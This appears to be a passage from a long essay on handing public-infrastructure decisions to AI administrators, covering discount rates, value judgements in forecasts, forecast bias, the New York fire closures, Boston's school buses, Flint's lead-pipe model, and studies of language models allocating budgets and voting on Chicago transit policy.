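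Prices can favour places as well as people. Dunton (2026), in *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance*, reports that the Treasury revised the manual in February after concerns that earlier guidance had benefited London and the South East. According to the Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, the Treasury makes clear in the new edition that no single headline number determines value for money, and tells decision-makers to consider risk, effects on different groups and benefits that have no price. An AI administrator told only to maximise the ratio of benefits to costs would therefore go against the Treasury's guidance.

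### Why use the same figures everywhere?

Economists have good reasons to object to letting each government department choose its own figures, even though these figures are open to dispute. Suppose a city's roads department discounts at 2 per cent and its parks department at 5 per cent. The first proposes a road bridge and the second a footbridge, each costing $10 million and bringing benefits of $25 million in 30 years. The road bridge's benefits are worth $13.8 million today, so it passes, while the footbridge's are worth $5.8 million, so it fails, although the two bridges have the same costs and benefits.

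Shared figures also make it harder to favour one project. A mayor who can choose the discount rate for a stadium tram can probably find one that justifies it. If the same rate applies to everything, changing it to help the tram will also affect projects and bills she would rather leave alone.

Britain's cut soon had a side effect of this kind. In September 2026 an opposition politician asked how it affected the cost of the government's deal with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands, which involves payments over 99 years. A minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), that the payments were still £101 million a year in today's money and that only the calculation of their present value had changed. A lower rate raises the present value of distant costs as well as distant benefits, so ministers could not raise one without the other.

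Freeman and Groom would let public bodies depart from the common rate only because of a project's timing or risk. But they admit that adjusting the estimated benefits can have the same effect as changing the discount rate. A planner who has to use 3 per cent could assume that the value of preventing floods will rise 1 per cent a year faster than inflation. The barrier would then be worth about $113 million, almost the same as at 2 per cent. The assumption might well be right, but an auditor who checked only the discount rate would miss it.

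An AI administrator that applied the same figures to every project would be impartial and non-partisan, but the figures would still favour some kinds of work over others. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, for example, a city has much less reason to lay water mains that will last a century than to patch the ones it has.

Freeman and Groom also want the Treasury to use one discount rate for each level of risk and length of time, and to stop asking for results at alternative rates. This would give officials less room to pick the answer they like. But councillors who saw only the result at 3 per cent would not know that the barrier passes at 2.2 per cent. For projects that affect later generations, Freeman and Groom would instead publish the undiscounted benefits for each year, so that people can discuss fairness separately. An AI administrator could easily also report the discount rate at which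 each decision would change.

### Is a forecast free of values?

Prices are fairly obviously matters of judgement. Forecasts look more like facts, because whether a pipe contains lead does not depend on anyone's opinion.

The philosopher Richard Rudner challenged this view in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

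Suppose a city doesn't know which of its buried pipes are lead, as happened in Flint, Michigan. Digging up a pipe costs $5,000. If *p* is the chance that a pipe is lead and *H* is the harm of missing it, the city should dig when

*pH* > $5,000, or *p* > $5,000/*H*.

The city should dig wherever the chance of lead is above 10 per cent if it puts the harm at $50,000, but only where the chance is above 25 per cent if it puts the harm at $20,000. A crew would therefore dig up a pipe with a 15 per cent chance of lead only if the city used the higher figure.

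Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report the probabilities of hypotheses without accepting or rejecting them, and let other people decide what to do. People with different things at stake may use the same forecast. A 15 per cent chance of lead might persuade the parents of a new baby to buy a filter, but not the city to dig.

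Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 15 per cent has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 15 per cent. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of confidence in something means accepting a further claim about that confidence. He seems right, and his reply works well for an adviser, such as a predictive model that gives engineers a list of percentages and leaves them to decide which pipes to dig up.

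An AI administrator that sends out the crews has to decide whether to dig, not just report percentages, and if it doesn't dig, a family may go on drinking from a lead pipe. A council could keep Jeffrey's division of labour by setting the harm figure itself and leaving the system to calculate the threshold. The council would also have to decide whether to use one figure for every home. Because young children are especially vulnerable to lead, it might choose $50,000 for homes with children and $20,000 for the rest. The crews would then treat identical pipes differently.

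Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argued that values can affect a forecast before anyone reports a probability. In one of her examples, pathologists looked for tumours on liver slides from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. Others who examined the same slides years later counted different numbers of cancers. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous risks making regulators too strict, while calling it harmless risks making them too lax. Douglas thought scientists should consider those consequences when classifying the slide.

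The same problem could arise with the pipes. Suppose the city's old records mark some of them "copper?" in pencil. The model gives one street an 8 per cent chance of lead if the modellers treat those pipes as copper, and 14 per cent if they leave those records out. If the city digs only where the chance is above 10 per cent, that choice determines whether it digs on that street.

The modellers could report both results, and Jeffrey's defenders should probably ask them to. But ten such choices with two options each produce 1,024 possible forecasts, and a large model may involve many more than ten choices. Nobody could read all those forecasts, so the modellers have to make most of the choices themselves.

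Evidence can settle some of them. If the city digs up a random sample of pipes, it can check whether about one in ten of those rated at 10 per cent is lead. The sample has to include pipes below the threshold, because a city that digs only where the model predicts lead won't find the lead pipes the model missed. Checking 200 pipes at $5,000 a dig would cost $1 million, and the council would have to decide whether better forecasts were worth that much.

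### Forecasts that miss in one direction

The modellers in the lead example are at least trying to get the answer right, but in transport, people sometimes have a reason to want a particular forecast.

*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2005) compared forecasts with actual traffic for 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries. The rail lines carried on average 51 per cent fewer passengers than predicted, and nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high. Half of the road forecasts missed by more than 20 per cent, but the errors went in both directions, and actual traffic was on average slightly higher than forecast.

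Honest mistakes should be more evenly split between too high and too low. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues suspected that promoters exaggerated because cities compete for rail funding and a high forecast helps them win. People who had worked on the rail projects often named deliberately slanted forecasts as a cause of the errors.

Later research gives a more favourable picture of road forecasts. Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues (2022), in *The changing accuracy of traffic forecasts*, studied 1,291 road projects in the United States and Europe. Traffic was on average 6 per cent lower than forecast, and the typical error in either direction was 17 per cent. After they adjusted for high unemployment following the 2008 financial crisis, traffic was 1 per cent higher than forecast. More recent forecasts were also more accurate. Forecasts for toll roads seem to be worse. Robert Bain's *Error and optimism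 bias in toll road traffic forecasts* (2009) found that traffic on more than a hundred toll roads averaged 23 per cent below forecast. Bidders for a toll road, like cities that want a railway, often gain from a high forecast.

This pattern fits the theory that incentives distort forecasts, but it does not prove it. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that selection can produce the same result without dishonesty. Suppose a city is considering ten tram lines, each of which would carry 10,000 passengers a day. The forecasts are evenly spaced from 5,500 to 14,500, so they are right on average. If the city builds the two lines with the highest forecasts, which average 14,000, ridership will be 29 per cent below forecast.

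Replacing a promoter's consultant with an AI forecaster might remove the temptation to exaggerate, provided the promoter doesn't supply the assumptions about fares and population growth. It would not remove the selection problem, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. An optimizer that picks the best of 10,000 plans is even more likely than a city choosing among ten tram lines to pick one whose forecast is too high. It will also tend to prefer new kinds of project to routine maintenance, because the benefits of new kinds of project are harder to predict.

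The usual remedy is to correct a forecast using the results of similar projects. Flyvbjerg has long recommended this, and HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2022) includes guidance on adjusting for optimism. If a city expects 20,000 passengers a day on a new tram, applying the average shortfall from the rail projects Flyvbjerg studied would reduce that to about 9,800. But those projects are decades old, and the city's planners may argue that their tram is more like recent projects, whose forecasts were more accurate. If the tram needs 12,000 passengers a day to justify its cost, the choice of comparison projects determines whether the city builds it.

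## What happened when cities planned services by model?

A city can judge a planning method by what happened to the people who depended on the service. New York used models to help decide which fire companies to close, Boston used them to route school buses and set school hours, and Flint, Michigan, used them to find lead pipes. Hardly anyone opposed the stated goals, but each city ended up in a serious dispute.

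### New York's fire companies

Between 1963 and 1968, fire alarms in New York almost doubled, from 116,000 a year to 227,000, while the city's firefighting resources hardly grew. Some fire companies, each a crew with its own engine or ladder truck, answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, nearly one an hour. The budget director under Mayor John Lindsay, a reformer, turned to RAND, a research organisation that had grown out of analysis for the US Air Force. In 1968 the city and RAND set up the New York City-RAND Institute. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) is partly a first-hand account, since Kolesar was one of the modellers. Lindsay had not consulted the agencies first, and some of their staff thought the researchers were spies for City Hall.

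The goal was to reduce deaths and property damage with the money available. Nobody knew how many lives a faster fire engine would save, so the modellers used response time as a stand-in. In a 1975 article that Thomson (2012) quotes, they presumed that quicker arrival would mean smaller losses, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown".

Much of their advice relied on a simple law. If *N* companies share an area *A* evenly, each covers a patch of size *A*/*N*, and the distance across a patch grows with the square root of its size. The average distance to a fire is therefore roughly

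*D* = *k*√(*A*/*N*),

where *k* is a constant. The modellers then looked for places with such short response times that the city could close a company and still leave them "as good as or better than other regions of the same hazard".

Suppose the fire department puts two districts in the same hazard class because their buildings are alike. Each covers four square miles, and *k* is 1 for simplicity.

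| | Crowded district | Quiet district |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 8 | 4 |
| Fires a year | 800 | 200 |
| Average distance to a fire | 0.71 miles | 1.00 miles |
| Average distance after losing one company | 0.76 miles | 1.15 miles |
| Extra distance a year, over all fires | 39 miles | 31 miles |

Under the modellers' rule, the crowded district should lose a fire company, because engines there would still travel shorter distances than in the quiet district. A city that wanted to minimize the total distance to fires would close a company in the quiet district instead. The modellers' rule gives residents similar protection wherever they live, while minimizing total distance counts every fire equally. Green and Kolesar describe a later model, published in 1976, with a parameter that fire chiefs could set anywhere between these two aims.

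The table also assumes that every company is at its station. Wolfe's *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies*, a defence of the fire chief John O'Hagan by a member of his family, quotes a RAND report that about half the companies in the Bronx were typically busy at eight o'clock on a summer evening. If half the crowded district's companies are out, its average distance rises to one mile, the same as in the quiet district with all four companies at home. The modellers knew about this problem, and RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) includes the alarm rate and the time a company spends on each call. But the 1975 siting model, which was central to some of the later closures, used static response times, which don't account for companies already out on a call.

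In November 1972 New York City disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and moved seven others. It also began sending fewer companies in the first response to alarms that seemed less serious. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the modellers' own 1975 account, credits these changes with saving over $5 million a year and with "a more equitable distribution of fire companies".

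Larger cuts followed when the city ran short of money. From 1974 the mayor's office asked for closures outright, and by 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies. The models helped officials find the closures that would lengthen response times least, though Green and Kolesar add that many other considerations mattered, "some overtly political". The modellers did not choose the size of the cuts. The firefighters' union and the affected neighbourhoods sued and lost, partly because the city could cite the analysis.

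Politics also blocked changes that the modellers thought would improve protection. The union defeated their plans to put more companies on duty in the evening, when fires peaked. In *Improving Fire Department Productivity* (2018), Swersey, another of the modellers, recalls an analysis for Trenton, New Jersey, which found that the city could have better protection with fewer companies. The mayor abandoned the plan in an election year.

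### Did the closures burn the Bronx?

During the 1970s, fire and abandonment emptied large parts of the South Bronx and other poor neighbourhoods. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, blame much of this on the cuts that RAND recommended. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who study the spread of disease in cities, began investigating the models in 1973. They describe fire as a contagion. A burnt building drives out tenants, nearby landlords stop maintaining their property, and neglected buildings catch fire more easily. If the city withdraws fire companies, more fires destroy buildings and the process speeds up.

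In 1976 the city's housing chief, Roger Starr, proposed "planned shrinkage", which meant concentrating service cuts in declining neighbourhoods so that more people would leave. The Wallaces think the city had already been doing this for years. They show that RAND staff supplied fire figures to Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the adviser who urged President Nixon to treat race with "benign neglect". This is evidence of how politicians used the figures, but it does not show that anyone chose the 1972 closures to empty a neighbourhood.

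The Wallaces' technical criticisms are stronger. According to Thomson, they said the modellers judged plans by calculated travel time rather than by deaths, injuries and damage, and tested some models only against a simulation, not real fires. The Wallaces also found that the city had generally removed fire companies from areas with many fires.

In *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, published in the journal Management Science in 1980, the modellers complained that the Wallaces had responded to a paper that barely mentioned New York by repeating allegations they had made for more than three years. Wolfe, citing the same journal, reports that the city had 5.4 deaths per thousand building fires in 1972–78, down from 6.1 in 1958–71. The Wallaces had projected 340 deaths for 1976, and 289 people died.

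These figures are evidence against the claim that firefighters became much worse at saving lives, but not against the claim that closures led to more fires, because deaths per fire can fall while the number of fires rises. Fires in vacant buildings also lower deaths per fire. By Wolfe's own figures, 7,024 fires in vacant buildings killed three people in 1970, while 32,342 residential fires killed 249. By 1976, vacant or partly vacant, deteriorating buildings accounted for a third of building fires in the Bronx.

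The journalist Joe Flood revived the charge in *The Fires*. According to its subtitle, a computer formula helped burn down the city, and the publisher's description blames RAND's modelling for fires that displaced more than 600,000 people. Flood himself gives politics a larger role. He argues that O'Hagan used the models to justify decisions he wanted, and that officials passed over closures in wealthier, politically influential neighbourhoods and moved down the list to poorer ones that could not fight back.

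Wolfe answers that Flood cites no internal memo showing how the department chose, and that RAND "was not in the room" when it did. She says that of the twelve backup companies Flood discusses, the city disbanded seven and redeployed five nearby, only one of them more than a mile away. She also counts ten companies gained and five lost in the Bronx between 1965 and 1977. But the department had added most of its new companies by 1968, before the cuts, so a count that starts in 1965 obscures what residents lost afterwards.

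If Flood is right about the list, the department broke its own rule to protect people with influence, which is a failure of impartiality. But Thomson shows with later closures that even an honest department can end up directing cuts at the areas with the most fires. The city closed six companies in 2003 and proposed closing 20 more in 2011, using simpler measures such as average response times and the number of runs. She found that 21 of the 26 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. In good years the city adds companies where there are many fires, which shortens response times there and makes those areas look well supplied when money runs out.

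Recent work on the 1970s fires points to landlords. Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx* reviews *Born in Flames*, a 2025 book by the historian Bench Ansfield, who traces the arson to government-backed insurance policies that let landlords insure buildings for far more than they were worth. One landlord paid $5,000 for a building and insured it for about 50 times as much. The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?* cites a study that linked these policies to 13,000 extra fires in New York state in one year. Ansfield's book also stresses that arson surged in cities across the United States in the same years, which closures in New York can't explain.

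Public housing in the Bronx hardly burned, although it relied on the same fire department, but concrete towers don't burn like old tenements, which weakens the comparison. A more telling comparison is with the thousands of homes the city took over from landlords who owed taxes. These also escaped the arson, and nobody could profit from burning them. By Wolfe's figures, building fires across the city then fell by about a fifth between 1976 and 1978 without the lost fire companies being restored, though the department changed its statistical categories in 1977.

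The evidence supports the claim that the city cut fire protection in places that badly needed it, but it does not establish that the models, or even the closures, caused the wave of fires. The closures may well have made matters worse, because a fire engine that arrives late can let a fire destroy a building or spread next door. Measuring that effect would require comparing blocks that lost a fire company with similar blocks that kept theirs. The city also reduced the crews on its remaining engines and ladder trucks in 1975, and over the fiscal crisis it cut the department's workforce by 19 per cent but its companies by only 7 per cent. Some of the harm the Wallaces attribute to closures may therefore have come from smaller crews, which the siting model had not recommended.

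### Boston's buses and school hours

Boston's public schools spent more than a tenth of their $1 billion budget on transport. Planners drew bus routes by hand for 125 public schools and over 80 private and charter schools. In 2017 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave them a routing algorithm, which *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes in detail.

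The algorithm first assigns children to stops within a permitted walking distance, then joins the stops into routes for each school. It keeps several sets of routes per school, some using fewer buses and others giving shorter rides, and chooses among them for the whole city at once. A school's best routes may end at a time or place that makes it hard for the buses to serve another school. In the team's tests, keeping two sets per school and choosing them jointly improved results by 20 per cent over using each school's best set.

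The district chose to save money without giving children longer walks or rides. The algorithm found a plan with 530 buses, compared with 650 in the manual plan. Officials wanted a smooth transition, so they removed only 50 in the first year, which still saved almost $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes, though some children may have had longer rides. The change was still close to the kind of improvement that a council can accept without deciding whose time matters more.

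The team then worked on school start and finish times. In 1990 the city had divided its schools into groups starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and promised to rotate them every five years, but it never did. By 2017, 74 per cent of high school students started before 8:00, although doctors recommend later starts for teenagers. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. Poorer high school students were more likely to have the earliest starts.

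After consulting the public, the district settled on four aims. It wanted fewer high school students starting before 8:00, fewer elementary pupils finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special education students, and lower transport costs so that it could spend the savings in classrooms. It wanted to meet these aims equitably. The team expressed them as a weighted sum,

minimise *w*₁*H* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*S* + *w*₄*C*,

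where *H* is the number of early high school students, *E* the number of late elementary pupils, *S* a penalty for unsuitable hours at schools with high special needs, and *C* the cost of transport. The weights stood for policymakers' priorities, and the team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs.

The schedule that officials chose would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. It would also have freed as much as $18 million for classrooms. In December 2017 the elected mayor's appointees on the School Committee unanimously approved the policy behind it.

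The new schedule would have changed the hours of about 85 per cent of schools. Some elementary schools would have started so early that the school day ended soon after lunch, and parents protested at public meetings. Officials withdrew the schedule within weeks. Bertsimas and colleagues describe the withdrawal as a delay to allow time to adjust the weights and constraints.

None of the four aims included how far a family's hours would move, so the weighted sum scored a two-hour change in a school's start time the same as a ten-minute change if the results were otherwise equal. A penalty for changing the old schedule could have limited disruption, but it would have protected the families the schedule already suited, who were often richer. Bertsimas and colleagues found that schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates to the district's survey on start times, so maximising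 the survey score would have given those families less say.

Civil-rights groups, including the Boston branch of the NAACP, nevertheless objected that the new schedule was inequitable. They argued that it would fall hardest on low-income families and families of colour, who often had inflexible working hours and would struggle to pay for extra childcare. This could be true even if the team's figures were right, because the new hours could be spread more equally between rich and poor neighbourhoods and still be harder for a cleaner to manage than for a lawyer. The dispute was partly about whether equity meant distributing start times equally or placing an equal burden on families.

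Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, argued in the Boston Globe that people should not blame the algorithm for doing what school officials had asked. The algorithm had met its targets, but the committee had endorsed general criteria, and many parents objected when they saw what those criteria meant for their own child's school. A family could favour later starts for teenagers and still think they did not justify sending a six-year-old to school at dawn.

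Bertsimas and colleagues hoped that leaders could replace "the political whims of special interest groups" with an objective standard that the community agreed on. Their own survey shows why this is difficult. Preferences differed widely even within single schools, and each extra point of satisfaction across the city could require dozens more buses. People agreed more readily on the broad aims than on how much of one to give up for another.

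### Flint's lead pipes

Flint's problem was closer to a purely technical one. A service line, the pipe that connects a home to the water main, either contains hazardous metal or doesn't. Residents and officials both wanted the hazardous lines replaced, but finding them was difficult.

In 2014, emergency managers appointed by the state to cut Flint's costs switched the city's water supply from Detroit's system to the local river. Officials failed to treat the river water properly, so it corroded the pipes, and residents drank water with elevated levels of lead for nearly two years. The state and federal governments later provided more than $125 million to replace service lines. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers began helping the city in 2016.

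The city had over 100,000 handwritten index cards about its pipes, but they were unreliable. Crews and inspectors eventually checked 1,489 homes that the records listed as copper, and about a quarter had some other material in at least one section of the line. The first excavations found lead in 165 of 171 homes, but that rate was misleading. Officials had picked those homes partly because they expected to find lead, and most were in three neighbourhoods.

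The researchers built a model that estimated the chance that each home had hazardous pipes. It combined many small decision trees trained on the age, value and location of each property, the old records, and the pipes that crews had already seen. A second statistical layer adjusted the estimates by neighbourhood, relying more on the citywide pattern where crews had seen few pipes.

The researchers then proposed a method for choosing which homes to inspect. It favoured those whose pipes were hardest to predict, because digging at a home with a 50 per cent chance of lead gives the model more information than digging at one with a 99 per cent chance. In the early months they also chose representative samples, which they needed to correct for the first excavations. They updated the estimates after each round, and the plan was to send replacement crews first to the homes most likely to have lead,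 rather than wait for a fixed threshold.

The model was correct for about 92 per cent of 1,606 test homes that were not in its training data. Abernethy and colleagues report that it identified 97 per cent of hazardous lines. At that rate, if 10,000 homes had such lines, the model would miss 300 of them.

In 2017 crews inspected 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228, or 70 per cent. The next year, under a new contractor, the city stopped using the model and dug across whole blocks. Crews excavated at 10,531 homes and found pipes to replace at only 1,567, or 15 per cent. Alexis Madrigal reported the figures in The Atlantic in early 2019.

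This is good evidence that the model helped crews find lead, but the two percentages exaggerate its effect. By 2018 crews had already replaced the pipes at many of the homes most likely to have lead, so the rate would probably have fallen anyway. The model also did not determine every choice in 2017. Abernethy and colleagues had wide discretion over inspections but less influence over replacements, which were politically harder. For the first large group of replacements, officials had favoured homes with pregnant women, young children, veterans or elderly people.

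Residents had reasons to want every home checked. Officials had told them the water was safe when it was not, and the disaster had begun with a measure to save money. A resident whose records said "copper" might know neighbours with the same entry who turned out to have lead. When a crew dug up one side of a street and skipped the other, people on the skipped side were left wondering. The mayor also faced pressure to show work in every part of the city, and the contractor's manager said she did not want to explain to a council member why no work was being done in that member's district.

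But crews could check every home without fully excavating each line. Abernethy and colleagues put the cost of replacing a line at about $5,000, and the cost of a full dig that found only copper at $2,500. Crews could inspect a line for as little as $250 using a truck that loosens soil with water and sucks it out through a hose. These prices give the following costs per hazardous line replaced.

| Share of homes with hazardous lines | Full excavation at every home | $250 inspection first |
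|---|---|---|
| 77% | $5,747 | $5,325 |
| 15% | $19,167 | $6,667 |

The truck can't dig through pavement and failed in 20 to 25 per cent of attempts, so the real savings would be smaller. Even so, when few homes have lead, cheap inspections make it much less expensive to reassure everyone.

In 2019 the city agreed to return to the model under a revised settlement with the residents and campaigners who had sued over the pipes. These plaintiffs were among those who wanted the model back, because crews digging up copper pipes could have been replacing lead ones elsewhere.

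### Facts, goals and authority

Better evidence could have settled some of these disputes but not others.

| | Facts | Goals | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York fire companies | Did closures make fires worse? | Equal response times, or the least harm from fires? | Did influential neighbourhoods escape closures? |
| Boston school hours | How many buses would each schedule need? | Which families should have the less convenient hours? | Did approval of broad criteria cover each school's new hours? |
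| Flint lead pipes | Which homes had lead? | Find lead fastest, or check every home? | Should officials or residents decide when a home was safe enough to skip? |

Crews in Flint could dig and learn within a day whether a prediction was right. New York had no such test, because it could not rerun the 1970s with the fire companies still in place. Its modellers could measure travel time far more easily than lives saved, so the city had precise figures for travel time, which was only a substitute for what residents cared about. An AI administrator with better software would have the same difficulty wherever the harm takes years to appear or has several causes.

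None of these cases shows a model favouring a political party. Flood accuses officials of favouring influential neighbourhoods, and Boston's critics complained about the burden on particular families. Officials who dishonestly alter a list of closures should be investigated, but if the list faithfully follows a disputed goal, the public should debate the goal. New York may have needed both an investigation and a debate. When a city says only that "the model decided", it is hard for the public to tell which is needed.

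Technical progress can narrow a dispute about goals. In Flint, the $250 inspection reduced the conflict between finding lead quickly and checking everyone. Boston's routing algorithm made later starts for teenagers cheaper than hand-drawn routes would have. But as long as the district reused each bus for several schools, some children had to start early or finish late, and no algorithm could determine which children should.

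## Do language models have spending preferences of their own?

Boston's officials gave their software four aims and weighed them against each other, so parents who disliked the new school hours could at least dispute those aims. A city could give a language model a much looser request, such as to spend next year's money well, because the model can interpret vague instructions. The model would still have to assign an amount to every line of the budget. If those amounts consistently favour some kinds of spending, the model has a spending preference in the sense that matters to residents, whether or not it has anything like desires.

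### Four models divide a budget

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked four models to divide the national social budgets of Spain and Germany. In April 2026 they tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok-4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. They told each model to act as a public policy expert, gave it a total to spend ($390 billion for Spain) and described the country's main problems. They listed twelve areas of spending, split into 72 sub-categories, and asked for percentages that added up to 100, with a short justification for each. They did not tell the models what the budget should achieve. Each model answered six times for each country, for a total of 48 budgets.

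The researchers compared the models' allocations with an approximate reference budget based on OECD and Eurostat figures. Pensions and other spending on older people take 40 to 45 per cent of that budget, and no model allocated close to that share.

| Share for pensions and older people | Spain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.6% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.4% | 13.7% |
| Grok-4 | about 11% | about 15% |
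| GPT-4o | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| Average of the four | 15.3% | 14.1% |

On Spain's budget, the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o comes to $69 billion a year.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each proposed almost the same budget for Spain as for Germany, although the prompts described different problems. Claude Sonnet 4 put pensions ahead of health in Spain, where the prompt stressed ageing and underfunded long-term care, and health ahead of pensions in Germany. A model's country of origin predicted little about its budget. The most similar pair was the American Claude Sonnet 4 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. Their budgets for Spain had a correlation of 0.99, which means that the lines that got more money from one model also tended to get more from the other, even though the amounts differed. GPT-4o differed from the others by spreading the money more evenly.

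### Is an unusual budget a biased one?

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models share an implicit social policy. They think it comes from the training data, because people write far more about the housing crisis and youth unemployment than about pension contributions. This may be right, but the comparison with real budgets is weak evidence for it.

The reference does not cover the same areas as the prompt. The midpoints of its categories add up to 93.5 per cent, but those categories leave out education, justice and the environment, which the models had to fund. In Spain, the models put roughly 40 per cent of the budget into areas for which the reference lists no share, so their shares for the other areas were bound to look small. A fairer comparison uses only the five areas that appear in both.

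| | Models' average, whole budget | Reference, whole budget | Models' average, five areas only | Reference, five areas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% | 42.5% | 26% | 49% |
| Health | 18.6% | 27.5% | 31% | 32% |
| Family | 5.9% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5.5% | 19% | 6% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 2% | 15% | 2% |

The shortfalls in health and family spending almost disappear. Pensions still get only about half their reference share, while the allocations for employment and housing look even more generous than before.

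Part of that remaining pattern may come from the form the models had to fill in. Pensions and older people had five of the 72 sub-categories, and housing had seven. A model that gave every sub-category the same amount would spend 6.9 per cent on pensions and 9.7 per cent on housing. Those shares are close to GPT-4o's 7.9 per cent for pensions and the four models' average of 8.7 per cent for housing. If the researchers had split pensions into fifteen sub-categories, the models might well have spent more on pensions. The Spanish prompt also listed the housing crisis and youth unemployment among the problems to solve, so a planner with no prior leaning might have moved money towards them.

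Even a perfect reference would not be neutral. Spain spends so much on pensions because earlier parliaments promised them and older people vote. A model that copied the existing shares would favour the winners of past elections, and one that departed from them might only be making changes a reforming government would ask for. A minister could not cut pensions to 15 per cent of the budget in one year without breaking legal commitments, but the prompt called for a division of the money, not a plan for reaching it.

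The disagreement between the models is stronger evidence. All four received the same headings and the same list of problems, so those can't explain why one model gave pensions three times as much as another. In six Spanish budgets each, Claude Sonnet 4 gave pensions between 24 and 26 per cent of the budget, and DeepSeek-V3 gave them between 12 and 20 per cent. If the two models were interchangeable, their ranges would fail to overlap only about twice in a thousand tries, though anyone who compares many pairs of models across many areas of spending will find some striking gaps by chance.

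The study's statistical tests overstate how certain the differences between models are. They rank the budgets and measure how far the models' average ranks differ. With four models and six runs each, that measure cannot exceed 21.6, but the paper reports 49.5 for spending on justice. The researchers seem to have counted each sub-category as a separate observation, although sub-categories within the same budget depend on each other.

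Some of the models also gave different answers to the same prompt. DeepSeek-V3 allocated anywhere from 7 to 24 per cent, or $27 billion to $94 billion, to health in Spain. It would be odd to call such variation a preference, but it would still affect residents who depended on the hospitals.

In Germany the models did not differ clearly on education or employment, and Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that specific information in the prompt made the models' answers more similar. If so, a council might reduce differences between models by writing detailed instructions. However, the German prompt also mentioned housing shortages in large cities, and the models still disagreed about housing.

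These are social budgets. A list of water mains would probably leave less room for disagreement, because the model could work from break rates and repair costs. But without instructions, it would still have to choose between saving repairs and saving household-days.

### A simulated vote on Chicago's buses

A study closer to infrastructure had language models vote on a transport policy. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) began with a conventional mathematical model of Chicago in which residents with different incomes choose between bus and car. More drivers slow traffic for everyone, and the transit agency has to cover its costs from fares, a sales tax, a fee on drivers and a fixed subsidy. The researchers adjusted the model until it closely matched real figures such as transit's share of trips, which is 30 per cent in the data and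 29 per cent in the model.

They then gave the fare, the tax and the driver fee three levels each, which makes 27 policies. For each policy, the model calculated the total benefit to all travellers and the benefit to the worst-off traveller. The current policy was dominated, meaning that other policies improved both.

Next, 77 copies of a language model each represented one of Chicago's community areas and ranked up to five policies. If no policy had a majority of first choices, the researchers eliminated the least popular one, transferred its votes, and repeated this until one policy won.

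| Policy | Sales tax | Fare | Driver fee per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 1% | $1.25 | None |
| Highest total benefit | 1.5% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Best for the worst-off traveller | 1.5% | $0.75 | $1.00 |
| GPT-4o agents' choice in all ten rounds | 1% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents' choice in six rounds | 0.5% | $0.75 | $0.50 |

In the other four rounds the Claude agents picked the same policy as the GPT-4o agents.

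The utilitarian and egalitarian answers differ here by only 50 cents on the driver fee. Whether to help everyone or the worst-off therefore matters less in this model than the sales tax, which both answers set at the same rate and neither set of agents chose. When the researchers added local data on income and transit use, the language models split completely on the tax. GPT-4o's agents chose 1 per cent in all ten rounds, and Claude's chose 0.5 per cent in all ten. Claude's votes were also more scattered. Without the local data, they were about as spread out as votes divided evenly among 16 policies, compared with seven for GPT-4o.

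The agents' aversion to taxes may have come from their prompt, so it does not show that language models dislike taxes. The prompt told each agent to serve its own community and to consider disposable income, money left for non-essentials, and access to daily destinations. The first two concern household money. The prompt cannot explain the difference between GPT-4o and Claude, however, because both received the same instructions.

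The agents played voters, who may properly favour their own neighbourhood, while an administrator such as a transit agency has to serve all 77. A model might vote for low taxes on behalf of one area and still recommend the policy with the highest total benefit if the city asked for that. There was no real referendum to check the agents against, so nobody knows how well either model predicted what Chicagoans wanted. In Houston, the highest tax and driver fee scored best in the mathematical model for both total benefit and the worst-off traveller, while GPT-4o's agents chose the lowest tax in every round. Yan and colleagues suggest this may show sensitivity to local political culture, but it could equally reflect a stereotype of Texas.

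The experiment is relevant to cities that might use simulated residents as a cheap substitute for public consultation. Switching software suppliers could change such a city's sales tax, and the result would still be labeled as the residents' choice.

### When a person has the last word

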